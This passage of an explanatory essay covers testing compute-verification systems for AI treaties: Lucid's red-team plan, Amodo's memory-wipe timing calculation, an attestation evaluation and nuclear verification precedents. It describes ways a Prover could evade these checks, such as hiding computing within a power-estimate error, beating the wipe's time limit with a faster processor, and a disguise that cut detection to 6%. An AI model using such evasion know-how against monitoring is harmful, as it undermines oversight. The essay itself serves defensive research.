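The institute's red team writes the test plan, and Lucid does not see it beforehand. The planned attacks include false power readings, forged attestations, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid and the institute agreed before testing to publish the results, including failures. The agreement matters because a company selling verification hardware has a reason to keep quiet about a successful attack.

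Lucid has also published targets by which others can judge the project:

- estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%, measured against benchmarks
- detect an unauthorised change in the chips' location
- detect network traffic above an agreed limit
- fix every flaw rated high or critical that the tests reveal

If the power estimate is off by 10%, a Prover could hide a tenth of its computing within the error. That is less than two chips' worth on a cluster of 16 chips, but 10,000 chips' worth on a cluster of 100,000. The error could also be larger than the benchmark shows, because a benchmark measures known workloads and a Prover could choose ones that increase the error. The last target is easy to meet if the red team finds little, so its value depends on how hard the team tries, as with the AI models that survived public red-teaming. None of the targets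 limits false alarms.

All this comes from Lucid Computing's own description of its plan, which contains no test results. The company acknowledges that scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem, that the project cannot check undeclared chips, and that it is not a "treaty-grade verification stack".

The red team's independence is also limited, because the institute hosts the project and has agreed to install the devices in its own cluster. The team is still much more independent than a builder testing its own work, and it can attack the real machines in ways that a contest's rules might forbid.

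### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Amodo is building a pilot for recomputation. Its system uses network taps to record the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It then checks the recorded outputs with DiFR, which compares them with the outputs of a re-run and allows for small numerical differences. Amodo describes the pilot only briefly and reports no results.

Amodo also produces a status report that grades progress on the parts such a system needs. According to Lucid Computing, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms and much less on turning them into a working installation. It grades four areas as not on track: the security of the servers that re-run the work, verification reporting, checks that network taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Lucid and Amodo both sell this kind of work, so they have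 an interest in showing that much remains to be done, but Amodo is also one of the main builders in the field it is grading.

Amodo has itself tested the memory wipe, a component that would remove a half-trained model that a Prover could otherwise keep in memory between periods of declared inference. As samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*, a post on Amodo's blog, the Verifier sends a short starting number from which the Prover calculates enough data to fill the whole memory. The Verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for an answer. A Prover that kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing data.

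The method is secure only if this recalculation takes longer than the time limit. Amodo's main processor could perform 40.9 million of the necessary steps per second. With a limit of one millisecond, that gives:

40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 steps

Amodo therefore arranged the data so that recalculating any requested piece takes at least 65,536 steps. That is about 1.6 times as long as the time limit allows, so a processor twice as fast could cheat. Amodo thinks one millisecond is a generous allowance for a data-centre network, and a shorter limit would increase the margin.

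The engineers first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. They then measured the method's speed on H200 hardware. From those measurements, they estimate that wiping the memory of one GB200 tray, a larger and newer machine, would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because a disk slows down sharply after the first few gigabytes. A cluster that had to stop for a day each time could not be wiped very often.

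These tests measured speed and involved no attacker. samdorey had to correct the post because the first version of the calculation left out part of a security requirement. A red team would have every reason to look for such a mistake, which a speed test would not reveal.

Attestation has been tested by organisations that wanted it to work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both sides approved the code before Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions entered a protected part of Google's hardware, and neither side saw the other's data. The test is useful evidence that the procedure can protect both sides' secrets in a live evaluation, but AVERI had to rely on hardware that Google ran.

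### Testing ways to cheat on a nuclear treaty

Amodo names two nuclear programmes as models for AI verification. The first is Project Vela, which DARPA (then ARPA) began in 1959 to find ways of detecting nuclear explosions. It paid for a worldwide network of more than 100 standard seismographs, and for satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The first two satellites launched in October 1963, days after a treaty banning nuclear tests there came into force.

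Vela's scientists also tested a way to cheat. In 1959 theorists had suggested that an explosion in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less than one in solid rock. In 1964 the United States exploded a nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome, which left a cavity. Two years later it exploded a smaller device inside the cavity. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than the same explosion would have produced in solid salt, so negotiators had to take the method seriously. The experiment came seven years after the idea and required nuclear devices, which no prize contestant could have supplied.

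Even a detector developed over years can produce an ambiguous result. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion, somewhere near the South Atlantic. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many specialists disagree. Cankaya expects the same difficulty in AI verification. If a re-run produces the wrong result, the cause could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. He wants the system's builders to test it for common false alarms, and the two sides to agree in advance how they will investigate an alarm.

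The other model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans had not ratified it, partly because they doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August and September 1988 each country exploded a device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it with their own equipment. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules and brought the treaty into force.

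The experiment tested how accurately each side could measure an explosion the other had announced, but it did not test concealment. It let both governments compare results from the same event on instruments they trusted, an opportunity that an American contest would not give China. An equivalent for AI might have each country run a declared mixture of training and inference on a small cluster while the other's engineers measured it. The experiment took about nine months from the governments' agreement in December 1987, compared with 18 months for Lucid.

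### Prizes in arms control

In 2012 the US State Department held a prize contest that offered $10,000 for ideas on how the public could help with arms-control transparency. The first prize went to Lovely Umayam, then a graduate student, for Bombshelltoe, a website that introduces nuclear issues through culture and the arts. Other winners proposed an online game and a phone app. Entrants did not have to show that their ideas could detect a violation, and the department could hardly have expected a working instrument for $10,000. Like the ELK contest, the State Department's contest did more for education than for the technical problem.

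The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has run contests on narrower problems. For its 2017 robotics challenge, it asked for robots that could either float on a pond of spent nuclear fuel carrying an inspector's camera or drive through a storage area and count containers. Teams demonstrated their robots in Australia that November, and the agency went on to develop a floating design for its inspectors. In a later contest, it supplied radiation measurements from spent fuel and asked for better software to turn them into images.

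The IAEA's contests had a clear test and a likely user, which many of the larger prizes lacked. The agency could write the test because its inspectors already did these jobs by hand, and the agency itself was the likely user. But the robots only had to work well, and did not have to withstand a government trying to deceive them. The closest equivalent in AI verification would be a prize for a faster memory wipe or a cheaper network tap, after someone else had decided what would make either one secure.

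### What a prize could supply

| Test | Who attacked the system | Hardware | Time | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry study | Its own authors | Up to eight GPUs | About 117 GPU-hours of runs | Code and results public |
| Lucid's testbed | The host institute's red team | Two servers in a working cluster | 18 months planned | Results to be public, including failures |
| Amodo's memory wipe | Nobody | A Raspberry Pi and H200 hardware | Not stated | Method and results public |
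| Project Vela | Government scientists | Nuclear devices, satellites and seismographs | Years | Partly secret |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Nobody | Two national test sites | About nine months | Shared between two governments |
| IAEA robotics challenge | Nobody | Robots built by the teams | Months | Mostly open |

AI verification most lacks independent attackers, which are also what a prize could most easily supply. Two researchers invented all 20 families of disguise in the telemetry study. A contest with even 30 teams, each trying a few ideas of its own, would test far more of what a Prover might do, and each attempt would need only a rented GPU.

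Hardware is harder to test. Contestants could attack Amodo's memory wipe at home, since it runs on a Raspberry Pi, and small versions of other devices may also be practical. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people, where participants thought that demonstrations of network taps using off-the-shelf parts could come close to representing what a treaty would need. A sponsor could mail the same kit to every team. But testing the security of a whole data centre, including whether a guard would notice a swapped cable, requires a site like Lucid's and people with permission to tamper with it.

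A prize can speed up work that many people can do at once, such as work on disguises, but it does little to shorten the months engineers need to install equipment in a working cluster.

An open contest also can't reproduce the secrecy of a real attack. Cankaya points out that a government could rehearse on a copy of the verification system and use only the attacks that had worked reliably. An organiser can prepare for this by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the detector. The fifth round of the telemetry study made this assumption, and one disguise cut detection to 6%. A contest that hid the detector from entrants would have been less likely to find that disguise, and so more likely to overstate how well the detector works.
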